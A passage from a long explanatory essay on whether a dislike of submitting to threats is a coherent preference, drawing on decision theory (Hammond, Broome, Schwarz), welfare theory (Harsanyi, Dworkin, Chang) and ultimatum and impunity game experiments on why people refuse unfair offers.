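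*Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (Hammond, 1988) gives a reason to distrust preferences of this kind. Hammond studies decision trees, in which choices and chance events branch until each branch ends in a consequence. He calls an agent consequentialist if its choice among consequences doesn't depend on the structure of the tree. He also requires its behaviour in part of a tree to be consistent with its behaviour in the whole. He derives from these conditions and continuity that the agent must maximize expected utility.

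The shopkeeper who refuses extortion fails Hammond's test if consequences are only material losses, because she chooses to lose 10 after a flood but 20 after a threat. She passes if having complied with a threat is part of the consequence, because the flood and the threat then give her different pairs of consequences to choose between. A resolute chooser who cares only about material losses can't use this defence, since he would choose the smaller loss without a plan to keep to.

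Verbeek, in *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes*, identifies two assumptions behind consequentialism: considerations irrelevant to an agent's values should not determine its choices, and consequentialism is forward-looking. Submission aversion satisfies the first, since complying matters to the agent by its own values. It arguably satisfies the second as well. A critic might object that the threat is already in the past when the target decides, but the target can still decide whether to comply, just as a widow can still decide whether to keep a promise she made to her husband.

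But this defence weakens Hammond's condition. If the history of a choice can be part of its consequences, someone could write the shape of the whole tree into every consequence. No behaviour would then count as sensitive to the tree's structure.

### The charge of emptiness

The philosopher John Broome turned this worry into an argument in *Weighing Goods* (1991). In his example, as Mamou presents it, a man called Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that staying at home would make him look like a coward if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if the alternative was Rome. If staying at home counts as a different outcome in each case, his preferences are consistent.

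If any difference between two situations can make their outcomes different, anyone can explain away any circle of preferences in the same way, and transitivity rules out nothing. Broome calls this the emptiness problem. He suggests two remedies. The first treats two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second allows finer distinctions, but requires an agent to be indifferent between outcomes unless some difference between them justifies a preference.

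Both remedies require judging which preferences are rational, which followers of David Hume don't want to do. Hume held that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. A moderate Humean accepts any preferences that are consistent with each other. Broome argues that this position can't be sustained, because every pattern of choice is consistent if there is no limit on how finely people may distinguish outcomes.

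Submission aversion could survive either of Broome's remedies, provided there is a reason to mind losing 10 to an extortionist more than losing 10 to a flood. One plausible reason is that paying gives money to someone who has wronged the target. Another is that it lets him direct what the target does. But on Broome's view the target's preferences count as coherent only if it has such a reason, so coherence is not a purely formal matter.

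Other philosophers have tried to answer Broome without going so far. James Dreier would accept Maurice's distinction only if his other preferences support it. Maurice would have to prefer turning down Rome and staying at home to going mountaineering, even though nobody could ever offer him that choice. Mamou replies with Mauricette, who has the same circle of preferences but chooses home over Rome because knowing that she could have stayed at home would make her homesick in Italy. Dreier's test rejects her because the alternative changes how she sees Rome rather than home, though her explanation seems as good as Maurice's. To cover every such case, agents would have to examine a great many impossible choices before they could claim to be rational.

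Philip Pettit thinks people are moved by the properties of outcomes, so decision theorists need ordinary psychology to decide which outcomes are the same. Mamou agrees that decision theory is incomplete but wants a separate normative theory of how agents should represent their choices. On his account, standard decision theory rests on the assumption that the description of a problem captures everything relevant to the agent, so it provides no way to judge whether that description is legitimate.

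The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects any substantial limit on redescribing outcomes. One way to do without limits is to treat an outcome as a complete world, which includes everything that would be true if the agent chose a particular act. The outcome of giving in to a threat then includes the fact that the agent gave in. If someone's preference seems irrational, Schwarz would criticize the desire rather than the description of the outcome.

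This seems the better way to handle submission aversion, because a stated preference with a definite strength avoids the emptiness problem that transitivity has on its own. A target that refuses the demand in the extortion game must have an s above 10. Suppose it later faces a demand for 10 backed by a threat to destroy 50, and can hire a guard for 15 who would make the threat harmless. With an s above 10, complying is worth less than −20, so the target should hire the guard. If it pays the extortionist instead, no single value of s explains both choices. An interpreter could still make the two choices consistent by supposing that the target also hates hiring guards. Broome is right that transitivity would never rule this out. But each such supposition attributes another concern to the target, which should show up in other choices, such as whether it employs guards when nobody is threatening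 it.

### A desire that does cause trouble

The freedom to value anything has a limit. In *A desire that thwarts decision theory*, Schwarz considers someone who must choose between an apple and a banana. She likes apples, but she has a stronger desire not to maximize expected utility.

Suppose an agent values an apple at 1 and a banana at 0, but loses 2 units of utility if she chooses an option that maximizes expected utility. If only the apple maximizes expected utility, it is worth 1 − 2 = −1, which is less than the banana's 0, so the banana maximizes it instead. If only the banana does, it is worth −2 and the apple 1, so the apple is better. If they tie for the maximum, both lose 2, which leaves the apple at −1 and the banana at −2, so they don't tie. Each assumption leads to a contradiction, and Schwarz concludes that at least one option has no well-defined expected utility.

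The trouble is that she has to know which option is best before she can value any of them, but finding the best one requires knowing their values. Submission aversion isn't circular in this way, because whether an act complies with a threat depends on what the threatener demanded and what the target does. The target can establish both before assigning any utilities, then subtract s from the utility of complying and compare the options.

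A closely related desire does fall into Schwarz's trap. Suppose the target hates being successfully manipulated, meaning that it hands over money when the threat has made this its best option. The penalty of 12 then applies only if complying is best. If it is, the penalty makes complying worth −22, and refusing at −20 is better. If it isn't, there is no penalty, so complying is worth −10 and is better than refusing. The two options can't tie either, because complying is never worth −20. People who say they won't let threats influence them may have something like this desire in mind. To be coherent, the dislike has to be of complying itself, whatever the reasons for it.

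### Whether the dislike counts the same loss twice

A coherent preference can still rest on an error. Many people hate giving in because they think it will encourage further demands. Someone who has already included those demands in the expected consequences of giving in may count them twice by adding a dislike of submitting.

Suppose complying with a threat costs the target 10 and refusing costs 20, as in the extortion game, but complying also leads to future losses of 6. Complying then costs 16 in total, which is still 4 better than refusing. If the target's utility function also includes a penalty of 6 for giving in, meant to represent those same future losses, it counts them twice. The target then values complying at −22 and refusing at −20, so it refuses and ends up 4 worse off than if it had complied.

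The error doesn't depend on these numbers. If complying leads to future losses of F, a target that counts them once refuses when F is above 10. If it adds a penalty of s, it refuses when F + s is above 10. So the penalty changes the decision only when F is below 10, where complying loses less than refusing. Once a threat has arrived, a penalty for losses the target has already counted can never improve its choice.

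The penalty can help a target that overlooks the future. If F is 14 and the target ignores it, a penalty of 12 makes the target refuse, which leaves it 4 better off. So the dislike can replace a calculation of future losses, but the target shouldn't add the two together. If the penalty also deters threats, the target has a reason to have the dislike, but for Parfit this wouldn't make it rational to act on the dislike.

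The main reply to the double-counting argument is that people can want or dislike something for its own sake, whatever the origin of the preference. People may like sweet food because the taste led their ancestors to energy, but that doesn't mean someone who orders a dessert for its taste has counted the calories twice. Evolution or upbringing may likewise have given people a dislike of submitting because it protected them from future demands, but they may now dislike submitting for its own sake. If so, −22 is the correct value for the target to assign to complying, and the target accepts a material loss of 4 to avoid submitting, which it minds more.

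Which description fits an agent depends on whether the dislike would remain if the agent were certain that no further threats would follow. If it would vanish, it was only standing in for future losses. Hume supports this test, since he thought a passion unreasonable only when it accompanies a false judgement. Harsanyi's *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* similarly distinguishes manifest preferences, which people show in their behaviour, from true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

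The answer may also be a matter of degree. Suppose the target's penalty falls from 6 to 3 when the target is certain that no more threats will come. Then half of the original penalty was double counting. If complying does lead to future losses of 6, the target should value complying at −10 − 6 − 3 = −19, and comply.

It can be hard to separate a concern for how something happens from a concern for what it leads to. *Purely Procedural Preferences in Auctions* (Chlaß, 2026) finds this problem in an experiment by Robert Sugden and Mengjie Wang. To see whether people resent unequal opportunities as such, Sugden and Wang had two players compete for the highest card and gave one of them more replacement cards. Chlaß objects that the extra cards either improved a player's chance of winning, in which case they had material value, or made no difference to the outcome, in which case they weren't opportunities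 by Sugden and Wang's own definition. She doesn't conclude that people care only about results. In her earlier study, appended to the paper, players with few options demanded compensation for their position or else set everyone's payoff to zero.

### Dignity and endorsement on reflection

A person can have a preference that isn't based on a mistake and still wish to be rid of it. Someone who can't bear to back down in arguments over parking spaces may know exactly what she loses by this and regret it. Whether an agent would endorse its dislike of submitting depends on what else it values. An agent that values dignity probably would.

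In *Dignity and the Value of Rejecting Profitable but Insulting Offers* (2015), Athanasiou, London and Zollman compare two conceptions of dignity. On the Hobbesian conception, a person's worth is a kind of price that depends on how much he can advance or frustrate other people's aims. On the Kantian conception, a person has a worth above any price because he is a rational being who sets his own ends. They offer these as simplified models, not complete accounts of Hobbes or Kant.

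Their example is a plumber who normally charges $50 an hour and has nothing to do today but watch television, which he doesn't enjoy. A wealthy neighbour knows this and offers him $6 an hour to move a sink. The plumber would privately accept $25, but he finds $6 demeaning, so he refuses and watches television. A Hobbesian plumber might wish for more, but he would take the job and see the offer as an ordinary use of a strong bargaining position.

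The Kantian in their model accepts unequal offers down to some threshold, below which she thinks the proposer is failing to treat her as an equal. If the threshold depends on her share of the total, she might accept 2 cents out of a nickel but refuse 2 cents out of $100. A Hobbesian could accuse her of having inconsistent preferences between 2 cents and nothing. Athanasiou and colleagues answer that each outcome has a monetary part and a dignity part, and that only the second offer involves a loss of dignity.

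This Kantian would not accept an insult for any amount of money, whereas a target with a submission aversion of 12 will give in if the extra loss from refusing exceeds 12 units. Her absolute preference causes difficulties under uncertainty. Suppose a well-paid job carries a tiny risk of an indignity. If she takes it, she seems to have put a price on her dignity. If she would never run such a risk, however small the risk and however large the reward, she violates standard axioms of decision theory. Athanasiou and colleagues leave this question open because their model doesn't depend on the answer.

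The model is an ultimatum game over one dollar in which the proposer doesn't know whether the responder is a Kantian or a Hobbesian. Suppose Kantians refuse any offer below a threshold of 30 cents. If the proposer offers 30 cents, everyone accepts and he keeps 70. If he offers nothing, Kantians refuse and Hobbesians accept, since they are assumed to accept when indifferent. When 40 per cent of responders are Kantians, offering nothing earns him 60 cents on average, so he offers 30 cents. When 20 per cent are Kantians, offering nothing earns him 80 cents on average, so he offers nothing. In general, he offers the threshold amount if the share of Kantians is at least as large as the threshold's share of the dollar.

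Hobbesian responders therefore profit from the Kantians around them. They can't get the same benefit by vowing to refuse low offers themselves, because proposers wouldn't believe them. Athanasiou and colleagues infer that Hobbesians have reason to encourage Kantian values in others. This can be true even of a Hobbesian who usually makes the offers. If he is the proposer 70 per cent of the time, but three times as much is at stake when he responds, he gains more from other people's Kantianism than he loses.

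Athanasiou and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a person who feels the pull of both conceptions, replacing the share of Kantians with the probability that she will act on Kantian reasons. If that probability is high enough, proposers make her respectful offers, so even her Hobbesian side has a reason to keep her Kantian commitments. Her Kantian side never has a reason to want more Hobbesianism. They consider this asymmetry the most important. Someone who refuses insults out of dignity can approve of her disposition openly and by her own standards, while a committed Hobbesian who wants respectful offers must hope that other people don't think as he does.

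When the same two people play twice, Hobbesians have reason to imitate Kantians in the first round. With a threshold of 30 cents and 20 per cent Kantians, a Hobbesian would refuse an insulting first offer about 58 per cent of the time, so that the proposer can't be sure which type he faces. This leads the proposer to offer 30 cents in the first round, which he wouldn't do in a single game. The imitation would achieve nothing if there were no real Kantians.

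These results support endorsing a disposition to turn down insulting bargains, but they offer much less support for refusing threats. Athanasiou and colleagues exclude offers that involve net harm, force or fraud. Their responder can lose only a potential gain, while a target of extortion can lose 20 units of what it already has. Deterrence also works differently, because a proposer can satisfy a Kantian by offering a little more, while a threatener can only choose whether to threaten. Athanasiou and colleagues assume that at most half of responders are Kantians, less than the two thirds needed to protect strangers in the extortion game.

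It is also unclear that handing over a wallet at gunpoint is undignified. A worker who agrees to a demeaning wage might seem to accept the employer's estimate of his worth, but someone who pays a robber accepts only that the robber has a gun. Under Kantian morality, the robber is wrong to treat his victim as a tool, but this is no reason for the victim to refuse and get shot. Athanasiou and colleagues discuss a related objection, that a Kantian in desperate need might accept an insulting offer without degrading herself. They say their model can allow for such exceptions, though they doubt that she ought to accept.

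A Kantian therefore has firmer grounds for endorsing the dislike in the deterrence game, where accepting after Grab might mean tolerating contempt in exchange for 3 units. In the extortion game, she could consistently dislike submitting and still think that submitting leaves her dignity intact. An agent that cares only about material gain might welcome the dislike as a deterrent, but would want to be rid of it once it had been threatened.

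### Whether others should give it weight

Other people may have no duty to satisfy a preference, even if its owner endorses it. Harsanyi is a utilitarian, so he judges policies by the total utility they produce. He measures utility by people's own preferences because he believes in preference autonomy, the principle that what is good for a person ultimately depends on what that person wants. Yet he excludes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they are true preferences in his sense. He argues that utilitarian morality rests on general goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else out of malice.

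*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) examines and revises a wider exclusion proposed by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Dworkin separates personal preferences, about one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, about what other people get. A white applicant to a segregated law school has a personal preference for segregation if he favours it because it improves his chances, and an external one if he favours it out of contempt for black people. Dworkin would ignore every external preference, including kind ones, because otherwise people's prospects would depend on how much others respect or like them.

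Dworkin called counting external preferences a form of double counting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring them would undercount the people who hold them, and Chang agrees that the phrase "double counting" assumes what Dworkin needs to prove. Chang still excludes external preferences, because utilitarianism gets its appeal from equal concern for everyone, and a preference that denies some people equal concern conflicts with that ideal.

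Several writers would count all preferences. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart held that no pleasure is bad in itself, and that we recoil from sadists because sadists in our world invariably do harm. R. M. Hare thought that cases in which malicious desires outweigh the suffering they cause are too fantastic to test a moral theory. Chang replies that such desires need not be fantastically intense if enough people share them. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who apply economics to law, would credit any taste that affects people's well-being, including a taste for fairness.

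The extortion game shows how this happens. In material terms, complying gives a total of 0 and refusing gives −25. If a target has a σ of 1, counting its spite adds 15 to the case for refusing, because refusal makes the threatener 15 worse off than compliance does. That is too little to close the gap of 25. But if a bystander with the same spite is watching, the two of them add 30, and refusal counts as the better outcome even though the target loses 20 units partly for the bystander's satisfaction.

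Spite falls under both exclusions, since it is malice and concerns what someone else gets. Harsanyi excludes envy by name, and his exclusion of resentment would also cover much of the anger and reciprocity that lead people to punish. Submission aversion is different because it concerns the agent's own conduct. A submission-averse target would be happy if the threatener gave up and prospered elsewhere, so Harsanyi's argument from goodwill gives no reason to refuse to help such a person.

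The dislike fits Dworkin's categories less neatly. It isn't about what others get, so it isn't external. But Chang notes that Dworkin never specifies what a good is, and suggests that he may have had sensory or physical experiences in mind. Not having submitted is hardly that sort of good. Dworkin would also disregard personal preferences that derive from political or moral theories, such as an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. He might disregard a Kantian's refusal to submit for the same reason.

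Chang thinks this goes too far. It would give a planner a reason to discourage environmentalists from recycling, because their satisfaction from it wouldn't count. His revised rule counts preferences about one's own life even when they have moral origins, and excludes attempts to impose those morals on others. This rule would count a target's wish not to submit, but not a citizen's wish that his neighbours never submit, however sincere. Without that limit, three onlookers who would each give 10 units to see a stranger refuse to submit could outweigh the 25 units that his refusal destroys.

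Once the dislike counts, its effect depends on whether one judges single acts or general rules. After a threat has arrived, refusal gives the higher total only if s exceeds 25, but a target with an s between 10 and 25 would also refuse. Harsanyi has another way to defend such a target, because he also gives some weight to people's freedom to choose. On his formula, an act with a lower total is permissible if the value of free choice makes up the difference, so refusal would be permissible if that value were at least 25 − s.

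Harsanyi, however, judges acts by rules and assumes that everyone knows the rules. If the rule is to comply, all threateners make threats, and each encounter yields a total utility of −s. If the rule is to refuse, strategic threateners give up, but unconditional ones still destroy 25 units in a fraction ε of encounters, so refusing is the better rule if s exceeds 25ε. If one threatener in ten is unconditional, s only has to exceed 2.5, far below the 10 that would make a target refuse of its own accord.

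If the dislike counted for nothing, this calculation would favour a rule of complying, because it counts extortion as a harmless transfer. That is a good reason to think the calculation omits something, such as the insecurity of living under threat. Chang mentions that the economist George Stigler doubted whether an offender's illicit gain is a gain to society at all. If the threatener's 10 units don't count, complying totals −10 − s, and refusing is the better rule whenever fewer than four in ten threateners are unconditional, even if nobody dislikes submitting.

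A dislike of submitting has a weaker claim to count when someone else would suffer for the refusal. A family that can't bear to pay a kidnapper has a preference about its own conduct, so neither Harsanyi's exclusion nor Chang's rules it out. But the hostage would suffer if the family refused, and under preference autonomy the relatives' wishes determine what is good for them, not what is good for him.

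## What experiments show about why people refuse

Spite, envy, reciprocity, anger and a dislike of giving in can all make someone turn down a small share of the money, so a refusal in an ordinary ultimatum game doesn't show why the person refused. These motives should lead to different behaviour if an experimenter changes what else the proposer could have offered, or makes refusal harmless to the proposer.

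### How often people refuse

*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the standard findings. An equal split is the most common offer, and about half of responders refuse offers of less than 30 per cent of the money.

Refusal rates vary a great deal with the setting. Espín, Exadaktylos and colleagues (2015), in *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining*, studied 713 residents of Granada in their homes. On average, they offered 46 per cent and would accept no less than 35 per cent. Students at Tilburg University were much more accepting in an experiment whose data Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe reanalyse. In one version, the proposer could keep 85 points and leave the responder 15, and refusing gave each of them 10. Refusing therefore took 5 points from the responder and 75 from the proposer. Even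 so, 81 per cent accepted, which means they were unwilling to give up one point to take 15 from the proposer.

One likely reason is that the Tilburg students made choices for both roles before learning which they would play, and people tend to be kinder in that position. Because such details affect the results so much, comparisons within one experiment are more informative about motives than the overall rates.

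### What else the proposer could have offered

*On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) kept a low offer the same and changed the proposer's alternatives. Responders refused the offer less often when the proposer had no fairer option. This is hard to explain by constant spite or envy, because the responder chooses between the same two divisions of money in every case.

The reciprocity model explains why a responder's reaction to an offer can depend on what else the proposer could have offered. Suppose a proposer keeps 8 units and offers 2. If his only alternative was to offer 5, the halfway point between his best and worst possible offers is 3.5, so his kindness is 2 − 3.5 = −1.5. A responder who cares enough about reciprocity will refuse. If his only alternative was to offer nothing, the halfway point is 1, so the same offer counts as kind.

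Anger could produce the same pattern, because a responder who knows that the proposer had nothing better to offer expects less and is less disappointed. So could a concern for dignity, since a low offer from someone with no choice is hardly an insult. The experiment counts against motives that depend only on the final amounts, but it doesn't show which of the other motives leads people to refuse. Falk and colleagues conclude that preferences over the division of money cannot *fully* explain refusals, so envy may still explain some of them.

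People also refuse less often when they think they are playing against a computer, according to *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability*. This is weaker evidence that intentions matter, because if no person receives the computer's share, there is nobody to envy or hurt, and every motive that involves another person's payoff predicts fewer refusals.

### Refusing when the proposer keeps his money

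In an impunity game, the responder can refuse her own share, but the proposer keeps his either way. Suppose he keeps 8 and offers 2. If she gives his payoff a negative weight of size w, accepting is worth 2 − 8w to her and refusing is worth −8w. Accepting is better by 2, however large w is. Envy makes refusal even less attractive, because accepting leaves her 6 behind and refusing leaves her 8 behind. The formulas for reciprocity and anger affect her choice only through w, so they too predict that she will accept.

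Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2009), in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, found that 30 to 40 per cent of responders refused unfair offers in impunity games, where refusing doesn't reduce the proposer's payoff, compared with 60 to 70 per cent in the ordinary ultimatum game. If the people who refuse in the impunity game would also refuse in the ultimatum game, roughly half of ultimatum refusals don't depend on hurting the proposer.

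Yamagishi and colleagues tested whether responders refused in order to tell the proposer what they thought of him. In a private version, the proposer never learned the responder's answer, and the refusal rate was similar. The researchers concluded that anger or moral disgust leads people to disregard the immediate consequences of their choices and behave consistently, which preserves their integrity and their reputation. This is close to Frank's view of emotions as commitments.

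Ma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, objected that participants in the private version may still have felt that somebody knew what they had chosen, because they handed their sealed decisions to an experimenter or entered them on a computer.

Ma and colleagues therefore ran their own version with 427 students in Hefei, China. Each student drew an envelope containing an offer and the money, took it into a cubicle, and either pocketed the money or left it in the envelope. The student then sealed the envelope and dropped it into a ballot box. An experimenter watched some students from inside the cubicle, while the others were alone. Some students were also told that the proposer would learn their answer, and others that he would not. The table shows how many refused 2 yuan when the proposer kept 8.

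| | Proposer would learn the answer | Proposer would not learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter watching | 59.2% | 58.3% |
| Nobody watching | 52.6% | 31.3% |

When nobody could ever find out, 31.3 per cent of students still gave up the money. Having either audience raised the refusal rate well above that, and having both made little further difference. Some of the refusals, though not all, therefore seem to be meant for an audience.

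A dislike of accepting an unfair offer, whatever happens to the proposer, could explain these private refusals. In this example, a penalty of more than 2 on accepting is enough. This penalty has the same form as submission aversion, but it isn't quite the same preference, because the proposer in an impunity game makes no threat for the responder to give in to. It is closer to the feelings of the plumber who would rather watch television than work for an insulting wage. *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* similarly suggests that people refuse because they don't want to be part of an unfair interaction.

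There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The sums were small, and Ma and colleagues told the students that the proposers were real when they were not. A student who suspected this might have been reacting to the experimenters. The students also answered a questionnaire about other possible offers, with no money at stake. Under the fully private conditions, 26 per cent said they would refuse 9 yuan out of 10, and they can't have resented getting too little. Some may have objected to unfairness in either direction, and others may have answered carelessly.

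Buskens and colleagues found far fewer impunity refusals in an experiment with real proposers. They recruited 156 students at Utrecht University, half as proposers and half as responders, for 48 rounds with changing partners. The proposer could offer either an equal split or 20 per cent. Only the responder knew whether a round was an ultimatum game or an impunity game, so proposers could not make lower offers in the impunity game. Responders refused 33.3 per cent of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5 per cent in the impunity game.

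This fits the motives that work through w much better than the earlier results do. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* likewise found that people refused unequal offers more often in the ultimatum game than in the impunity game. But Buskens and colleagues' result doesn't rule out the other motive. Among the responders whose brain activity they recorded, all 24 impunity refusals came from eight people. A small group who refuse on principle could produce that pattern.

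It isn't clear why the rates differ so much. Yamagishi and colleagues suggested that an earlier experiment found few impunity refusals because it avoided the words "accept" and "reject", but Buskens and colleagues used those words and still found few. They criticize the earlier work because experimenters often set the offers in advance, which may have made responders doubt that their choices affected anyone. Repetition could also matter, since someone might refuse one insulting offer on principle but lose interest after several, especially if she keeps switching between a game in which refusing hurts the proposer and one in which it doesn't.

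### Generous and ungenerous people who refuse

People who refuse unfair offers may be defending a norm of fairness that they follow themselves, or they may hate to see someone else get more. Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, tried to distinguish these motives by having the same people also play a dictator game, in which one person divides the money and the other has to accept the division. A generous division in this game can't be an attempt to avoid refusal.

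Brañas-Garza and colleagues ran the experiment with 754 adults, a representative sample of a city's population, and again with 623 university students. Participants divided €20 in each game. As responders, they stated in advance which offers they would accept. The researchers then compared people who gave half as dictators, people who gave nothing, and people who gave something in between.

In both samples, people who gave half or nothing as dictators were more likely to insist on an equal split as responders than people who gave an amount in between. An equal split was the minimum for 45 per cent of the city sample and 19 per cent of the students. In each sample, about 70 per cent of these refusers had given half as dictators, while 17 per cent of the city refusers and 15 per cent of the student refusers had given nothing.

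Brañas-Garza and colleagues call giving nothing in the dictator game, together with refusing unequal offers, an "unequivocal symptom of competitive spite". The evidence does show that many refusers aren't generous people enforcing a rule they follow. But someone who is selfish when unprovoked could also give nothing, since the recipient has done nothing kind or unkind to her, and then refuse low offers because she resents unkindness. A person who is too proud to accept a poor offer but has no interest in other people's welfare would behave the same way.

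Espín and the same three colleagues found further signs of spite in their Granada study. They measured patience by asking participants to choose between smaller payments soon and larger payments later. The most impatient people demanded about 4 to 6 per cent more of the money as responders than the most patient, and offered about 3 to 4 per cent less as proposers. If impatience made people eager to enforce fairness, the most impatient should have made fairer offers too.

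Espín and colleagues also considered whether impatient people were just bad at working out which choices would earn them the most. After controlling for mathematical ability, they found that impatient people lowered their partners' expected earnings without clearly lowering their own. This is what spite predicts, though the effects are small. The result also counts against the idea that people refuse as a calculated investment in their reputation, because patient people should be more willing to invest.

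The Utrecht experiment is evidence against constant spite. Buskens and colleagues gave participants a separate test in which they divided money with others. The test classifies people as altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive, and it classified none of the responders as competitive. Refusing an offer of 20 per cent out of constant spite would require a w above 1/4, which ought to show up in such a test. The prosocial responders also refused unfair ultimatum offers more often than the individualistic ones (46 per cent against 27 per cent). Most of these refusals must therefore come from a motive that the offer triggers, such as envy or a wish to repay unkindness.

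### The claim that spite is necessary

Within their model, which combines envy with a moral concern, Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe find spite both necessary and sufficient for refusing positive offers. The utility function is

(1 − κ) × own payoff − α × (amount by which the agent is behind) + κ × (payoff if the other person used the same strategy)

where κ is the weight on the moral concern. Because the people in this model never mind being ahead, and a responder never expects to be offered more than half, envy and spite have the same effect on what she accepts.

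Suppose, for simplicity, that people value money in proportion to its amount, and a responder receives an offer of a fraction x of the total. Accepting leaves her behind by 1 − 2x. If she would herself offer at least as much as she demands, the last term is the same whatever minimum she sets, because her double would accept her offer. She therefore accepts when (1 − κ)x − α(1 − 2x) is at least zero, which makes her minimum acceptable offer

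α / (1 − κ + 2α)

If α is 0.3 and κ is 0, she refuses anything below 19 per cent. If κ rises to 0.5, her minimum rises to 27 per cent, because the moral concern reduces the weight she gives to the money she is offered and her envy then counts for relatively more.

To see whether the model describes real people, Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe fitted it to the choices of 96 of the Tilburg students. Their preferred version divides the students into three types. About 38 per cent are fairly spiteful and would give nothing as dictators. Another 29 per cent are about half as spiteful and would give nearly 40 per cent of the money. Both types would refuse some positive offers. The remaining third show no significant spite or envy and would accept any offer. The model therefore reproduces Brañas-Garza and colleagues' finding that both generous and ungenerous people refuse.

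The model is much less accurate about how much people refuse. With individual estimates, it predicts an average minimum acceptable offer of about 3 per cent of the money, but Brañas-Garza and colleagues observed 33 per cent. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe present their predictions as qualitative, partly because the Tilburg games differed from a standard ultimatum game and produced few refusals.

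The impunity results are a more basic problem for the model, because envy gives responders a reason to accept in that game. The moral term can't make a responder refuse either, since she would be worse off if everyone turned down their own share. The model therefore predicts no refusals in the impunity game, but experiments have found refusal rates from 6.5 to nearly 60 per cent.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only people whose preferences fit the model. The model's utility function doesn't directly include reciprocity and has no term for disliking the act of accepting. A responder who has no spite but loses 3 units of utility by accepting an insulting offer would refuse 2 units out of 10 in both the ultimatum game and the impunity game. If people can have such preferences, spite is still sufficient for refusing some positive offers, but it is no longer necessary.

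### Whether anger causes refusals

More anger does not always lead to more refusals. Buskens and colleagues asked responders at the end of the session how they had felt about each kind of offer. Responders reported more anger about unfair offers in the impunity game, where they hardly ever refused them, than in the ultimatum game, where they refused a third of them. Buskens and colleagues suggest that people were frustrated at being unable to punish the proposer in the impunity game.

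This is strong evidence against the idea that anger overrides all concern for consequences. It is weaker evidence against the anger model, which also predicts that people will take the money when refusing can't hurt anyone, even if they are furious.

Buskens and colleagues also fitted four responders in each of the ten sessions with sensors that recorded brain activity and small movements of facial muscles. Unfair offers made people frown very slightly more than fair ones, and the effect was strongest for prosocial people in the impunity game. But frowning at an unfair ultimatum offer did not predict refusing it, and a pattern of resting brain activity that researchers associate with a tendency towards anger did not predict refusal either. Among prosocial people, that pattern was, if anything, associated with fewer refusals.

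The best physical predictor of refusal was a dip in the brain's electrical activity about a quarter of a second after the offer appeared. Researchers associate this dip with violated expectations. In the ultimatum game, it was larger after unfair offers than fair ones, mainly in prosocial people, and its size and position were related to whether they refused. Buskens and colleagues conclude that people refuse when an offer breaks their code of behaviour and refusing will affect the proposer.

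The brain measurements alone are weak evidence for this conclusion. Few participants wore the sensors, each received only about 20 unfair offers, and the dip predicted more refusals at one point on the scalp and fewer at another. Buskens and colleagues acknowledge that these are only correlations. They also found that among individualistic people, those who reported more anger refused more often, though they reported it after deciding and may have been justifying their decisions.

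Buskens and colleagues tentatively explain refusals by a wish to repay unkindness rather than a wish for equality, though their data provide only a little evidence on this. Refusing an ultimatum offer left both players with nothing, so it should have calmed people who refused out of envy. But people kept frowning after they refused, and refusal was more closely related to anger than to envy.

### Angry faces and stated threats

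In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (2014), Lawrence Ian Reed, Peter DeScioli and Steven Pinker tested whether an angry face makes a threat of refusal more convincing. According to Humintell's *Body Language in Negotiation*, more than 870 people took part online. Each played the proposer in an ultimatum game and saw a written demand from the responder with a film clip of an angry or neutral face.

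Responders demanded either half or 70 per cent of the money and threatened to refuse anything less. Proposers offered more to responders who demanded 70 per cent if they looked angry, but the expression made no difference when the demand was for half. Reed and colleagues argue that a threat to refuse less than half is believable even without anger. Few people would expect a responder to turn down 50 or 60 per cent, so a demand for 70 per cent is harder to believe. Reed told the Association for Psychological Science that expressions can make such a threat more believable because they are harder to control than words.

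This experiment measured whether proposers believed the anger, not whether angry people really refuse. In *Predictably angry*, van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues examined whether anger goes with destructive behaviour, and whether others can predict who will get angry at bad treatment. They photographed responders before telling them about the ultimatum game, then filmed them playing it. According to their subtitle, facial cues provide "a credible signal of destructive behavior", which deterrence by temperament requires.

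Dufwenberg and colleagues tested words instead of faces, with 294 participants at Virginia Tech. Each played 20 rounds in the same role with changing partners. Half the rounds used a deterrence game and half a longer version in which the first mover had to choose Grab twice. In half the sessions, the second mover could send the first mover a free-form message of up to 140 characters. Researchers classified a message as a threat if it expressed an intention to punish.

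The payoffs varied between rounds. In the deterrence game, the first mover always gained $10 by choosing Grab if the second mover accepted it, but the amount the second mover gave up by punishing ranged from $1 to $5. The table also shows the smallest w that would make a second mover punish.

| Cost of punishing | w needed to punish | Punished, no messages | Shared, no messages | Shared, messages allowed |
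|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.05 | 65% | 68% | 85% |
| $2 | 0.11 | 48% | 65% | 75% |
| $3 | 0.18 | 38% | 35% | 63% |
| $4 | 0.25 | 23% | 14% | 35% |
| $5 | 0.33 | 8% | 8% | 25% |

Most second movers would give up $1 to take $19 from a first mover who grabbed instead of sharing, but very few would give up $5 to take $15. Whatever their motive, the cost strongly affected whether they punished. First movers appear to have expected this, since they shared much less often when punishment was expensive.

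Messages made first movers share more in every version, and threats were especially effective. In the deterrence games, first movers shared 66 per cent of the time after a threat and 46 per cent after any other message. When first movers grabbed anyway, second movers punished them 43 per cent of the time if they had made a threat and 18 per cent if they had sent another message.

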